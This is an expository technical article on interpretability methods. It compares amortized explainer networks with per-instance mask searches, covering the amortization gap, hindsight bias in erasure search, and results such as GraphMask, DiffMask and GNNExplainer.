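# Amortized and Per-Instance Explanations of Neural Networks: How Each Fails

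## Two ways to explain one prediction

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can look at those numbers and tell why the network produced a particular output. Researchers therefore build explanations of single predictions. The most common kind marks the parts of the input that mattered, such as the words that led a classifier to label a restaurant review negative, or the image patch that led another classifier to output "beagle".

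There are two ways to get such an explanation. One is to run a search on that review or image alone, adjusting a selection of its parts until a small selection accounts for the output. This produces a per-instance explanation. The other is to train a second neural network, an explainer network, on a large collection of inputs so that it outputs a selection for any new input in one pass. Amortization means replacing a separate optimization for each input with one trained function that predicts the solutions.

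The same choice comes up when explaining a model's internal workings. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a network that predicts which features from a long list are active inside a model at a given moment. A search could instead find the active features separately for each moment. The two approaches can disagree about the same prediction, and it isn't obvious which answer to believe.

### Scoring an explanation

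Write f for the trained model, x for the input and e for the explanation. In the simplest case e is a mask: a set of numbers, one for each part of x, where 1 means "keep this part" and 0 means "remove it". Removal takes some care, because the model still expects an input of the usual size. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, covered the removed regions of an image with a constant colour, with noise or with a blurred copy. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, worked on language models and replaced each removed word with a learned stand-in vector b. Part i of the masked input x̂ is then

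x̂ᵢ = eᵢ xᵢ + (1 − eᵢ) b.

They avoided plain zeros because a zero vector may itself carry information for the model.

The next step is to run f on the masked input and compare the result with the original output. The fidelity loss, D, measures how far the output has moved. Keeping every part makes the fidelity loss zero and explains nothing, so the score also needs a sparsity penalty, a charge for each part kept. Together they give an objective that most of the methods discussed here share in some version:

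L(x, e) = D(f(x), f(x̂)) + λ × (number of parts kept).

The weight λ is the penalty for each part included in an explanation. A high λ gives short explanations that may fail to preserve the output, and a low λ gives long ones.

Published methods combine these pieces in different ways. De Cao and colleagues limited how far the output may move and minimized the number of words kept within that limit. In practice, this leads to the same sum with the weight on the other term. Fong and Vedaldi described a "preservation game", where the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the class score high, and a "deletion game", where it is to find the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers that score. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combined both goals and added a penalty on ragged masks.

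A count of parts also jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent, which lowers a loss by adjusting numbers in small steps, cannot work on it directly. Fong and Vedaldi let mask values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and penalized their sum. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), by Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, describes this substitution. De Cao and colleagues minimized the expected count, using random gates that often come out at exactly zero, because a part with a mask value of 0.1 still leaks information to the model.

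People want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. De Cao and colleagues chose not to evaluate their method against human annotations for the same reason. People mark the words they would have relied on, but the model may have relied on others.

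The objective L doesn't directly measure faithfulness either. A low score means the kept parts are enough to reproduce the output. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative whenever it contains "terrible" or "awful", and one review contains both. Keeping either word preserves the output, while keeping both doubles the size penalty without improving fidelity. So the best-scoring mask leaves out a word the model responded to.

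### Searching on one input, or training on many

A per-instance explanation solves

e(x) = the e that minimizes L(x, e)

from scratch for each x. Fong and Vedaldi's procedure starts from a circular mask in the middle of the image, computes how the score would change if each mask value went up or down a little, moves all the values accordingly, and repeats this 300 times. The mask is a coarse grid, 28 by 28 for one of their classifiers, which the method enlarges to the size of the image. Nothing that the search finds out about one image carries over to the next. The approach is still in use: *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs 2,000 steps per image.

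An explainer network g has parameters θ of its own, and training looks for

the θ that minimizes the average of L(x, g(x; θ)) over the training inputs.

After training, the explanation of a new input x is g(x; θ). Training doesn't require correct explanations of the inputs, since L can score any mask that the network outputs. Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network on 250,000 images. It could then process more than a hundred images per second without running the classifier again, whereas a search on a single image normally took more than 100 steps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) extends a current version in which the explainer takes as input the intermediate representations of the frozen model it explains.

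The two procedures are closely related because, as Amos (2022) points out in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, ordinary optimization is a special case of amortized optimization. If the training set contains only one input and the network's parameters are the mask values themselves, training the network is the same as searching on that input. With many inputs, the adjustment that would have changed one mask instead changes θ, which also determines the masks of all the other inputs. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, built both versions for models that process graphs. In one, a small network computes whether to keep each edge. In the other, each edge of the example under study has its own free value. Both versions use the same objective.

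In principle, sharing need not change the score. If g could represent any function and training found the optimum, minimizing the average of L would also minimize it on each input, and the network would score as well as a perfect search. Any difference in score arises because the network is too small, was trained on too few inputs, stopped training early, or lacks access to something the search can use. The resulting shortfall on an input is the amortization gap.

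People accept that shortfall because the searches are slow. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, used Shapley values to explain a sentiment classifier's predictions on restaurant reviews. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the words. A standard estimate from 200 masked copies of each text took about 3.47 seconds per text. Their trained network took under 50 milliseconds, and its results were closer to slower, more reliable estimates than the standard method's were.

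However, the network must first be trained on examples from a sampler that took about 184 seconds per text. Roughly 5,000 texts were enough for good performance, which comes to about 255 hours on one graphics processor. The network makes up for that time only after explaining about 270,000 reviews if the alternative is the 3.47-second method, or little more than 5,000 if it is the 184-second sampler.

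### The origin of the word

Amortizing a cost means spreading it out, and amortized optimization spreads the work of computing over many problems. According to Amos, the term came into optimization from work on probabilistic inference, which means working out the likely hidden causes of an observation. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used "amortized inference" for settings where a person or a robot faces many similar inference problems and can do part of the work in advance.

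Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to psychology. They contrasted amortized inference with "memoryless" algorithms, which handle each question separately. These algorithms are wasteful, because repeating a question takes as much computation as answering it the first time, but they guarantee that one inference will not interfere with another. Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people to judge whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, the answer to the easier question helped to predict the answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28), but it did not when the order was reversed. The correlation is modest, but it is what one would expect if people reused their earlier inferences.

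The best-known case in machine learning is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It describes each data point, such as an image, through a few hidden variables. Earlier methods often inferred those variables by running an iterative procedure for each data point. Kingma and Welling instead trained an encoder that takes a data point and directly outputs a probability distribution over its hidden variables. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) calls such encoders inference networks. An explainer network works the same way but infers masks instead of hidden variables.

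The analogy is imperfect because L, the score for masks, is only a stand-in for faithfulness. A mask with a worse score can therefore be the better explanation, as with one that keeps both "terrible" and "awful". An encoder that scores worse than a search, by contrast, has given a worse answer, because with the model held fixed, the encoder's objective differs from a constant by exactly the distance between the encoder's distribution and the correct one.

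Schlichtkrull and colleagues also use "amortisation" more broadly than Amos does. For them, it covers both training across many examples and a rule that the explainer may use only the information the model had at that point in its computation. An explainer can meet the first condition without the second, since a network trained on a whole dataset may still use the model's final output.

### Estimating an answer, or changing it

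Much of the literature treats amortization purely as a way to save time. The survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies explainer networks under "acceleration" and lists a possible loss of explanation quality as the drawback. That description fits some explainer networks much better than others.

Amortized explanation is suitable when a formula defines the target. The model and the method of removing features determine an input's Shapley values, even when those values take too long to compute. A network trained to predict them can be wrong without changing the correct values. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining predictions about time series such as heart recordings, trains a network this way. The exact computation takes 17.9 seconds for one heartbeat, so anyone can check the network's predictions against it.

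Whether an explanation solves an optimization problem doesn't separate the cases, because the same explanation can be described with or without one. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Amortization* that Shapley values are both an average over subsets of features and the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. That problem has a single solution, so the two descriptions give the same numbers.

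Masks are different because the target is any mask that minimizes L, and several may do so equally well. For the review with "terrible" and "awful", a search will return one word or the other depending on where it starts. An explainer network's output depends on how it was trained. Amos distinguishes regression, in which the network imitates precomputed solutions, from training on the objective itself, and warns that regression can fail when a problem has many solutions. If half the searches on such reviews kept "terrible" and half kept "awful", imitating them with squared error would push the mask values for both words towards 0.5, a mask that no search produced.

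Suppose a network is trained directly on L and processes one word at a time. It has to keep "terrible" because in some reviews that is the only damning word, and it has to keep "awful" for the same reason, so it will keep both when they occur together. It scores worse than the search on this review, but its explanation is more faithful. A network that processes the whole review could learn to drop one of the two words. In none of these cases does the network simply produce the search's answer faster.

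The more hopeful of two questions about amortization is whether sharing a network across images removes bad solutions. Dabkowski and Gal thought it did. They wrote that masks optimized on a single image "overfit to the specific image" and fail to capture the classifier's general behaviour, whereas a trained network acts as "some sort of a 'regulariser'", making some patterns of mask more likely than others. They presented this as an observation from practice and conceded that a network could in theory still learn deceptive masks.

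A shared explainer may overlook what is peculiar to an input. Chuang and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to the explainer learning the general distribution of explanations instead of concentrating on one instance, and Yang and colleagues suggest that their network may miss rare but important words. Suppose that the review classifier has memorized the name of one obscure restaurant and labels every review of it negative. A search on such a review can find the name. If the name appeared only twice in an explainer network's training data, the network may well miss it and mark "cold" and "slow" instead, as it would for any other bad review.

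## What is lost when one network explains every input

An explainer network that misses the obscure restaurant's name scores worse on that review than a good search would. Simple algebra shows how the two compare over a whole dataset.

Take N inputs, x₁ to x_N. Whatever parameters θ an explainer network has, its output g(xᵢ; θ) is one of the explanations that a search on xᵢ could have returned. Its loss therefore can't be lower than that of the best one:

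minₑ L(xᵢ, e) ≤ L(xᵢ, g(xᵢ; θ)).

This holds for every input and every θ. Adding it up over the inputs, and then picking the θ with the lowest total, gives

Σᵢ minₑ L(xᵢ, e) ≤ min_θ Σᵢ L(xᵢ, g(xᵢ; θ)).

A per-instance method minimizes the loss separately for each input, while an amortized network has to use one θ for all of them. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019), which maximizes a score instead of minimizing a loss, describes amortization as moving the maximum outside the average. The amortization gap on a single input is L(xᵢ, g(xᵢ; θ)) − minₑ L(xᵢ, e), which is never negative. The comparison is only valid if both methods use the same L and choose from the same set of explanations. For example, a search restricted to a 28 by 28 grid could well do worse than a network that outputs finer masks.

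So a trained explainer can't reach a lower L than exact per-instance optimization. If its explanation is still better, either a lower L didn't mean a better explanation, as with the review that contained both "terrible" and "awful", or the per-instance search didn't reach the lowest L.

Searches do fall short, especially on large problems. In *Amortized Variational Inference for Simple Hierarchical Models*, Agrawal and Domke (2021) fitted a model of film preferences either with separate parameters for each user or with a network that predicted those parameters. On 2,500 ratings, the two were about equally accurate. On 18 million, the network's version was thousands of nats better on test ratings, even though the separate parameters had almost ten times as long to train. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of one nat means that the model gives the data about 2.7 times the probability.)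 The most likely reason is that the separate parameters were not fully optimized, though the network may also have generalized better.

*Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) reports a similar result for recovering the rules that generate a fractal from pictures of it. Searches that started from a trained network's guess beat searches from random starting points, even when the random-start searches had twice the budget. On an outside benchmark, the same method matched the average accuracy of a leading per-image optimizer and failed less often, but the optimizer fitted most individual fractals more closely. Per-instance methods can also go wrong because of noise. Covert and colleagues showed that training on many noisy estimates of a fixed quantity averages the noise out, provided each estimate is unbiased.

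### Three inputs and one answer

Suppose that the ideal explanation of an input is a single number, that three inputs have the ideal values 0, 0 and 3, and that the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. A search on each input gets all three right. Now take an explainer so limited that it outputs the same value c every time. Its total loss is

c² + c² + (3 − c)²,

which is lowest at c = 1, the average of the three ideals. The losses are 1, 1 and 4. The odd input accounts for two thirds of the total, and the two ordinary inputs get a wrong answer as well.

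Adding more ordinary inputs increases the loss on the odd one. With 99 inputs at 0 and one at 3, the best shared output is 0.03. The average loss falls from 2 to about 0.09, but the loss on the odd input rises from 4 to 8.8 and now makes up 99% of the total. Anyone who judges the explainer by its average loss will see a large improvement and miss the increased error on the odd input. Squared loss still moves the output slightly towards the odd input. If the loss were the plain distance, the best shared output would be 0 in both cases.

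Real explainers give different outputs for different inputs, so the example applies to groups of inputs that a network treats alike. The reviews of the obscure restaurant may be the unusual inputs in such a group.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Write R(g) for the average loss of an explainer g over all the inputs that people will use it on, and R* for the average of the per-input minima. Three explainers matter here: g_best is the best one that the architecture can represent, g_train is the one with the lowest loss on the training inputs, and g_final is the one that training actually produces. Then

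R(g_final) − R* = [R(g_best) − R*] + [R(g_train) − R(g_best)] + [R(g_final) − R(g_train)].

The brackets measure, in order, limited capacity, failure on unseen inputs, and incomplete training. The first two can only add to the loss. Incomplete training sometimes reduces it, because stopping early can keep a network from overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in its training data.

The most careful measurements come from variational autoencoders, which have both an encoder and a decoder that turns hidden variables back into an image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, trained several on standard collections of small images. They then optimized the distribution over hidden variables without the encoder, separately for each of 1,000 training images (100 for the CIFAR photographs), until the score stopped improving. The amortization gap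 is this optimized score minus the encoder's score. They also measured a loss that affects both methods equally, caused by describing the hidden variables with simple Gaussian distributions.

| Images and encoder | Amortization gap (nats) | Loss from using Gaussians (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, standard encoder | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| MNIST digits, larger encoder | 1.11 | 1.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, standard encoder | 4.22 | 3.06 |
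| Fashion-MNIST clothing, larger encoder | 3.09 | 3.65 |
| Simplified CIFAR photographs, standard encoder | 37.47 | 14.75 |
| MNIST digits, linear encoder, fixed decoder | 43.22 | 1.91 |

Harder images widen the gap, and a larger encoder narrows it. In the first five rows, the decoder was trained along with the encoder and could adapt to it. The last row comes closest to explaining a finished model, because Cremer and colleagues kept a trained decoder fixed and replaced its encoder with a newly trained one that had no hidden layers. They chose such a weak encoder to produce a large gap, so 43 nats isn't typical. But weak encoders are common in interpretability. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is usually a single linear layer followed by a cutoff, and a gap can be proved for that design. All these figures may be slightly too low, since a search that stopped short of the optimum would understate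 the gap.

Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, isolated the encoder's error even more strictly. They generated 5,000 artificial data points from a known process, used that process as the decoder, and evaluated on the training points to exclude errors on unseen inputs. Their encoder had only two hidden units. Adding a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input made the inferred distributions more accurate. Such adjustments can't worsen the best achievable score, because setting them all to zero restores the original encoder. Pollastro and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to reach that score.

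Training does fall short in practice. *CogFormer* (2026) describes a single network that performs inference for a whole family of statistical models. With the same number of simulated examples, its errors were within about 15% of those of networks trained for a single model, but it captured the relations between parameters less well. More simulations reduced that gap, though some of the improvement may be due to better coverage rather than longer training, because every simulation is also a new training example. In one experiment in *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023), a small network could match separate fits exactly, but some runs had not converged after 20,000 steps. The outcome depended much more on the random starting point than it did for the separate fits.

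Unseen inputs pose a different kind of problem, one that a larger network can make worse. Cremer and colleagues trained on 50,000 clothing images and found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, particularly when the encoder was large. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, checked this on digits by freezing the decoder and retraining the encoder on the test images. Over the course of the original training, the test score became steadily worse with the ordinary encoder but hardly deteriorated with the retrained one, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder. A search doesn't have this problem, since it runs on the input it has to explain.

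### When the gap can vanish

The gap is zero only if one function maps every data point to the answer that a separate optimization would give it. Margossian and Blei split this into two requirements: such a function must exist, and the network must be able to represent it. They showed that for a broad class of statistical models the function exists, in general, only if each hidden variable depends on nothing but its own data point and parameters shared by all. In their simplest example, the best estimate of each hidden variable is a linear function of its data point, so an encoder has three numbers to learn, however many data points there are. It matched separate fits on 10,000 data points in about a tenth of the time.

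Other models need an encoder that receives more than one observation. In one artificial time series, each hidden variable also depends on the previous observation. An encoder that received only the current observation left a gap even with 20 units per layer, while one that received both observations closed the gap with four units per layer. A hidden Markov model, in which each hidden variable depends on the one before it, is harder to handle because every observation in the series affects each hidden variable differently. Margossian and Blei proved that for some of these models, no function of only part of the data gives the right answer for every hidden variable.

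Explaining a fixed model is easier in one respect. L(x, e) depends only on the input and the frozen model, so identical inputs have the same best explanations. For an explainer that receives the whole input, there is therefore always a function that gives a best explanation for every input, even if it must choose among ties. An explainer that processes each word of a review separately has the same problem as the encoder with too narrow an input, because the best mask for "terrible" depends on whether "awful" also occurs.

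The function from inputs to explanations may also be too complicated for the explainer network. If the classifier has memorized the names of a thousand restaurants, an explainer with no amortization gap must in effect have memorized them too.

Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, worked out which losses a better design can remove. A Gaussian process is a standard method for predicting a curve from a few measured points, with exact error bars. A neural process is a network that learns to do this in one pass. It computes features of each measured point, averages them into a summary, and predicts from that summary. Part of the loss comes from the summary's limited length. If the curves are smooth, this part shrinks quickly as the summary gets longer.

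Averaging features causes a further loss. For example, points measured at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average feature as points at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, but the network has to give both the same answer, much like the explainer with a single output. Also averaging the products of features removes most of this loss. With three features, it made the gap five times smaller for 50 points and fifty times smaller for 500.

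The loss that Young calls irreducible comes from mixing two kinds of information. The exact error bars depend on where the points lie and not on the values measured there. A neural process computes them from a summary of both, so its error bars move when only the values change. In a trained network, Young drew new values at the same locations and measured how much the predicted variance fluctuated. The part due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008 as the number of points rose from 5 to 1,000, while the part due to the curve itself stayed at about 0.21. More data won't fix this, but the loss is irreducible only for a given architecture, since a network that computed error bars from the locations alone would avoid it.

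### Does sharing act as a regularizer?

A regularizer is anything that discourages a training procedure from fitting accidents of its data. Dabkowski and Gal's remark that a shared masking network acts as one can be spelled out as an argument:

1. Some explanations with a low loss are misleading.
2. The misleading ones are erratic. They depend on accidents of one input, whereas good explanations change gradually from one input to similar ones.
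3. A network of limited capacity, trained on many inputs, can't reproduce erratic answers and falls back on what works for similar inputs.
4. Its explanations are therefore less misleading, although their loss is higher.

The best support for anything like this comes from *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), in which Shu, Bui and colleagues weakened encoders on purpose. In one version, they added random noise to the encoder's input images, which forces it to give similar images similar answers. The generative model's test score improved on all three datasets, including from 86.93 to 86.46 nats on MNIST and from 110.32 to 109.31 on handwritten characters from many alphabets (lower is better). A larger encoder worsened the MNIST score to 87.43. These scores depend only on the generative model, so weakening the encoder led to a better model.

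The reason is visible in the objective. Training a variational autoencoder maximizes, over the parameters of the generative model,

average of log p(x) − min_f [average of D(f(x), p(z|x))],

where f ranges over the encoders allowed, p(z|x) is the correct distribution of the hidden variables z for image x, and D measures how far f(x) is from it. The subtracted term is small only if some allowed encoder can predict the hidden variables well. Restricting the encoders thus penalizes generative models whose hidden variables are hard to predict, and training moves towards simpler ones.

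Restricting the explainer cannot improve a model that is already trained, because the model's parameters don't change. The restriction can only raise the explainer's lowest achievable loss on the training inputs. If a classifier were trained together with its explainer, the restriction could affect the classifier. Even in generative modelling, the encoder's effect on the model can be removed. In *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, Rohleff and Schropp (2026) study models of how patients respond to drugs and treat the encoder's influence as an error. They reweight samples from the encoder according to how probable the model makes them, and prove that the fitted model then approaches a stationary point of the true likelihood, however poorly the encoder has learned. Shu and colleagues had already shown that reweighting more samples weakens their regularizer.

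The noise method can still help on unseen inputs when the model is fixed. Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder and trained encoders with this method. On black-and-white digits, moderate noise improved the test score from 0.200 to 0.191 bits per pixel, but with the strongest noise the score was 0.201. On colour photographs, the best setting improved the score by 0.001 bits, and stronger noise made it worse. Training the encoder on extra images generated by the decoder worked better than noise on every dataset. This suggests giving explainer networks more inputs before making them weaker, which should be easy because the inputs need no labels.

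With the decoder frozen, though, a better score only means that the encoder has moved closer to the correct answer, which optimizing on each image would also achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' compression tests on digits, seven optimization steps per image, starting from the ordinary encoder's output, helped as much as the improved training did. This kind of regularization makes up for a weakness of shared networks, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better than optimizing on each image.

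The argument's remaining claim is that misleading explanations are erratic. The experiments on generative models can't test it because their objective, unlike L, ranks answers correctly once the model is fixed. The claim is plausible for some misleading masks, such as a faint pattern of pixels that happens to raise one image's score. It is less plausible for masks that exploit L in a regular way. For example, dropping the second of two damning words is a simple rule that a shared network could learn too.

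Smoothing also affects correct answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shu and colleagues proved that the best encoder trained with noise outputs a weighted average of the ideal answers for the training inputs, with nearby inputs counting most. As the noise grows, the weights become equal, so for three inputs with ideal values 0, 0 and 3, the output approaches 1. This moves the third answer closer to the truth if the search returned 3 because of some accident of the image and the true value was 0. But the same averaging hides a real difference if the model did something unusual on that input.

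The protection also depends on the explainer staying too weak to reach the lowest loss. If some misleading masks have that loss, any extra capacity or training that moves the explainer closer to it also brings those masks back.

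## When optimizing on a single input gives a misleading explanation

Suppose a network receives the digits 8 1 8 3 8 1 and must output whether the 8s outnumber the 1s. There are three 8s and two 1s, so the answer is yes. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves this answer will keep a single 8, because one 8 is more than zero 1s. But a network that answers such questions reliably has to count both the 8s and the 1s, so it used five of the six digits.

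Precision is the share of kept digits that the network used, which is 1 out of 1, or 100%. Recall is the share of used digits that the explanation kept, which is 1 out of 5, or 20%. The explanation contains nothing false, but it leaves out most of what the network did. If the answer had been no, the best mask would have kept nothing, since zero 8s don't outnumber zero 1s.

De Cao and colleagues, who used this kind of task as a test, call this problem hindsight bias. It means discarding part of the input because the output stays the same without it, even though the model used that part. The search can drop both 1s because it can rerun the network without them and get the same answer, but the network had to process them before it could produce any answer.

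A better search wouldn't help, because a single 8 is the mask with the lowest loss. Looking for the smallest deletion that changes the answer gives much the same result, because removing one 8 leaves two of each digit and changes the answer to no.

This kind of search is called erasure search. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used reinforcement learning to find the fewest words whose removal flips a model's decision. De Cao and colleagues use the term for finding the largest set of parts that one can remove without changing the output. An exact search may have to consider every subset, of which there are 64 for six digits and more than 33 million for a 25-word sentence.

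De Cao and colleagues ran the exact search on sentences of up to 25 words and compared it with two per-instance searches that need less computation. Gradient descent found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, and reinforcement learning did so for 9%. Practical searches therefore often miss the optimum, but they share more of its bias as they get closer to it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that some researchers have nonetheless used erasure search as the ground truth for judging other methods.

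For the counting task, De Cao and colleagues built a network whose workings they could check. Its first layer processes each digit together with the two digits named in the question and outputs a pair of numbers. A recurrent layer then reads these pairs in order. When they plotted the pairs, those for the digits named in the question were cleanly separated from the rest, so the first layer acts as a filter and the recurrent layer does the counting. A correct explanation at the first layer's output gives equal credit to every digit named in the question.

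De Cao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each method's credit was from this ideal. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and at most about 0.69. Exact erasure scored 0.27, and two methods that optimize noise on a single example scored 0.18 and 0.24. DiffMask, the explainer network they trained on many examples, scored 0.00.

### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran a similar test on graph neural networks, which compute a representation of each node from messages that arrive along its edges. Every test graph had a central node joined to between 6 and 12 others by coloured edges. The network had to decide whether edges of one colour outnumbered edges of another, and it classified every example correctly. It must have counted both colours, so the gold standard consists of exactly the edges of those two colours.

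One of the methods they tested was GNNExplainer, a per-instance method from 2019 that still serves as a baseline in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026). As Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) explain in *GNNExplainer*, it looks for the small subgraph G_S that shares the most information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant for a trained model, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the model most certain. There are too many subgraphs to try, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a free number, converts it to a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the edge by that weight. Gradient descent then minimizes

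−log P(y | weighted graph) + (sum of the weights) + (penalty on intermediate weights),

where y is the predicted label and each penalty has its own strength. At the end, the method discards edges with low weights.

This objective rewards certainty, regardless of how certain the model was on the full graph. In the counting task, removing edges of the rival colour makes the model more certain of a yes. The objective therefore favours discarding evidence against the output as well as surplus evidence for it.

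Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared these methods with their trained explainer, GraphMask, and with a per-instance version of it. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, per-instance | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
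| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortized | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The first three methods found essentially the same solution as in the digit example, keeping one edge of the winning colour when the answer was yes and nothing when it was no. GraphMask's F1 rose from 41.2 to 99.4 with amortization, but the trained version also had no access to the final output, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two changes removed the bias. The information bottleneck, which replaces messages with noise, also used a trained network here but reached only 52.6, so training on many inputs isn't enough for a good explanation.

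The task is close to a worst case for sparse searches because its edges are highly redundant. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern helped determine the label, and it recovered these patterns up to 43% more accurately than the alternatives. This is probably because a model needs most of a pattern to recognize it, so the smallest sufficient subgraph is nearly the same as the one the model used.

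Real graphs often contain redundant evidence. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma et al., 2023) compared explainers on molecules, proteins and social networks, and found that removing an explanation from a graph seldom changed the model's prediction. The rest of the graph must have held enough evidence for the same prediction. When that is the case, a search can leave out evidence the model used.

### A model without a known answer

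Schlichtkrull and colleagues also examined a question-answering model, for which nobody knows the correct explanation. The model passes messages between mentions of entities in a set of documents, through three layers, and picks the entity that best answers a query. For each method, they compared which layers held the important edges with how much accuracy the model lost when they removed all the edges in a layer.

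| Layer | GraphMask, per-instance (% of kept edges) | GNNExplainer (% of total weight) | GraphMask, amortized (% of kept edges) | Accuracy without the layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.4 | 4.3 | 51.6 | 33.1 |
| Middle | 8.6 | 11.9 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Top | 91.0 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 52.0 |

The model was 59.0% accurate with all its edges. Removing the bottom layer lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points and removing the top layer by only 7, yet both per-instance methods placed nearly everything in the top layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's choices and found that in most cases it had kept only top-layer edges leading to the predicted answer. Those edges are enough to reproduce the answer, but they don't show how the model arrived at it.

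The ranking of the layers in the removal test favours the trained explainer, but the size of the differences is hard to interpret. In another experiment, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, and the model was still 45.2% accurate. Losing the information in the bottom layer alone can't be worse than losing all of it, so something else must explain part of the fall to 33.1%. Probably the model was receiving patterns of messages unlike any in its training.

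An outside evaluation, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), didn't find that trained explainers are more faithful on real data. Randomly chosen edges scored better on unfaithfulness than established methods, including GraphMask and GNNExplainer. Either the methods or the measure could be flawed, and it's difficult to tell which without known answers. The counting tasks are artificial, but they are stronger evidence because their answers are known.

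Text models show the same pattern. De Cao and colleagues gave a question-answering model a passage about two American football teams and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Exact erasure search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", and discarded everything else, including the question. A model given only those two words has little else to choose as its answer. DiffMask also kept the words of the question, the verb "practice" and the other places that could have been the answer.

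Without amortization, DiffMask failed in another way. The amortized version learns replacements for masked parts that have to work for every input. When De Cao and colleagues optimized both the masks and the replacements for one sentence, the search masked every internal state of a sentiment classifier, at every layer. The replacements had been fitted to that sentence and could produce the right output alone. When they optimized the masks for one input without learned replacements, they found no meaningful pattern. They didn't try per-instance optimization with replacements learned from the whole dataset, which would have been a fairer comparison.

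### Masks that exploit unnatural inputs

Hindsight bias can occur on ordinary inputs, such as a sequence with a single 8, for which the network's output is correct. Per-instance searches can also find masked inputs on which the model itself behaves abnormally.

Fong and Vedaldi found this problem when they searched for small deletions that would stop a classifier from recognizing an image. For a picture of a cup, the search added structured swirls along the rim. In another image, it left a pole in place and drew sharp artifacts in the sky. These masks lowered the classifier's score, but we can learn little from them about how it handles normal photographs.

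Fong and Vedaldi added several constraints by hand. They applied each mask at slightly different random positions, so that it couldn't rely on exact pixels, and they penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The objective became

λ₁ × (amount deleted) + λ₂ × (roughness of the mask) + (average class score over small random shifts).

The coarse mask grid served the same purpose, and Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur to noise or a constant colour because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. They then simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion. The class scores fell quickly in every case, so the masks no longer depended on fine detail or on one way of deleting. However, the method did poorly on very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on size and roughness.

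Language models have a similar weakness. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", while the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about text passages shrank to 2.3 words on average. People scored 80.6 on the original questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones, which they preferred to randomly shortened questions only 54% of the time.

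Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in training teaches a model to be uncertain about meaningless inputs. They trained their models further to be uncertain about the shortened examples. A question that had been shortened to "did" was then shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?". The average length of the shortened questions rose to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. However, this method changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model as it is.

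Feng and colleagues took shortened sentences found with one model and gave them to a model with a different architecture, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests that misleading explanations are systematic rather than accidents of one input, so a shared explainer may not remove them. However, the sentences came from a dataset in which some words give away the label, so both models may have learned the same real cues.

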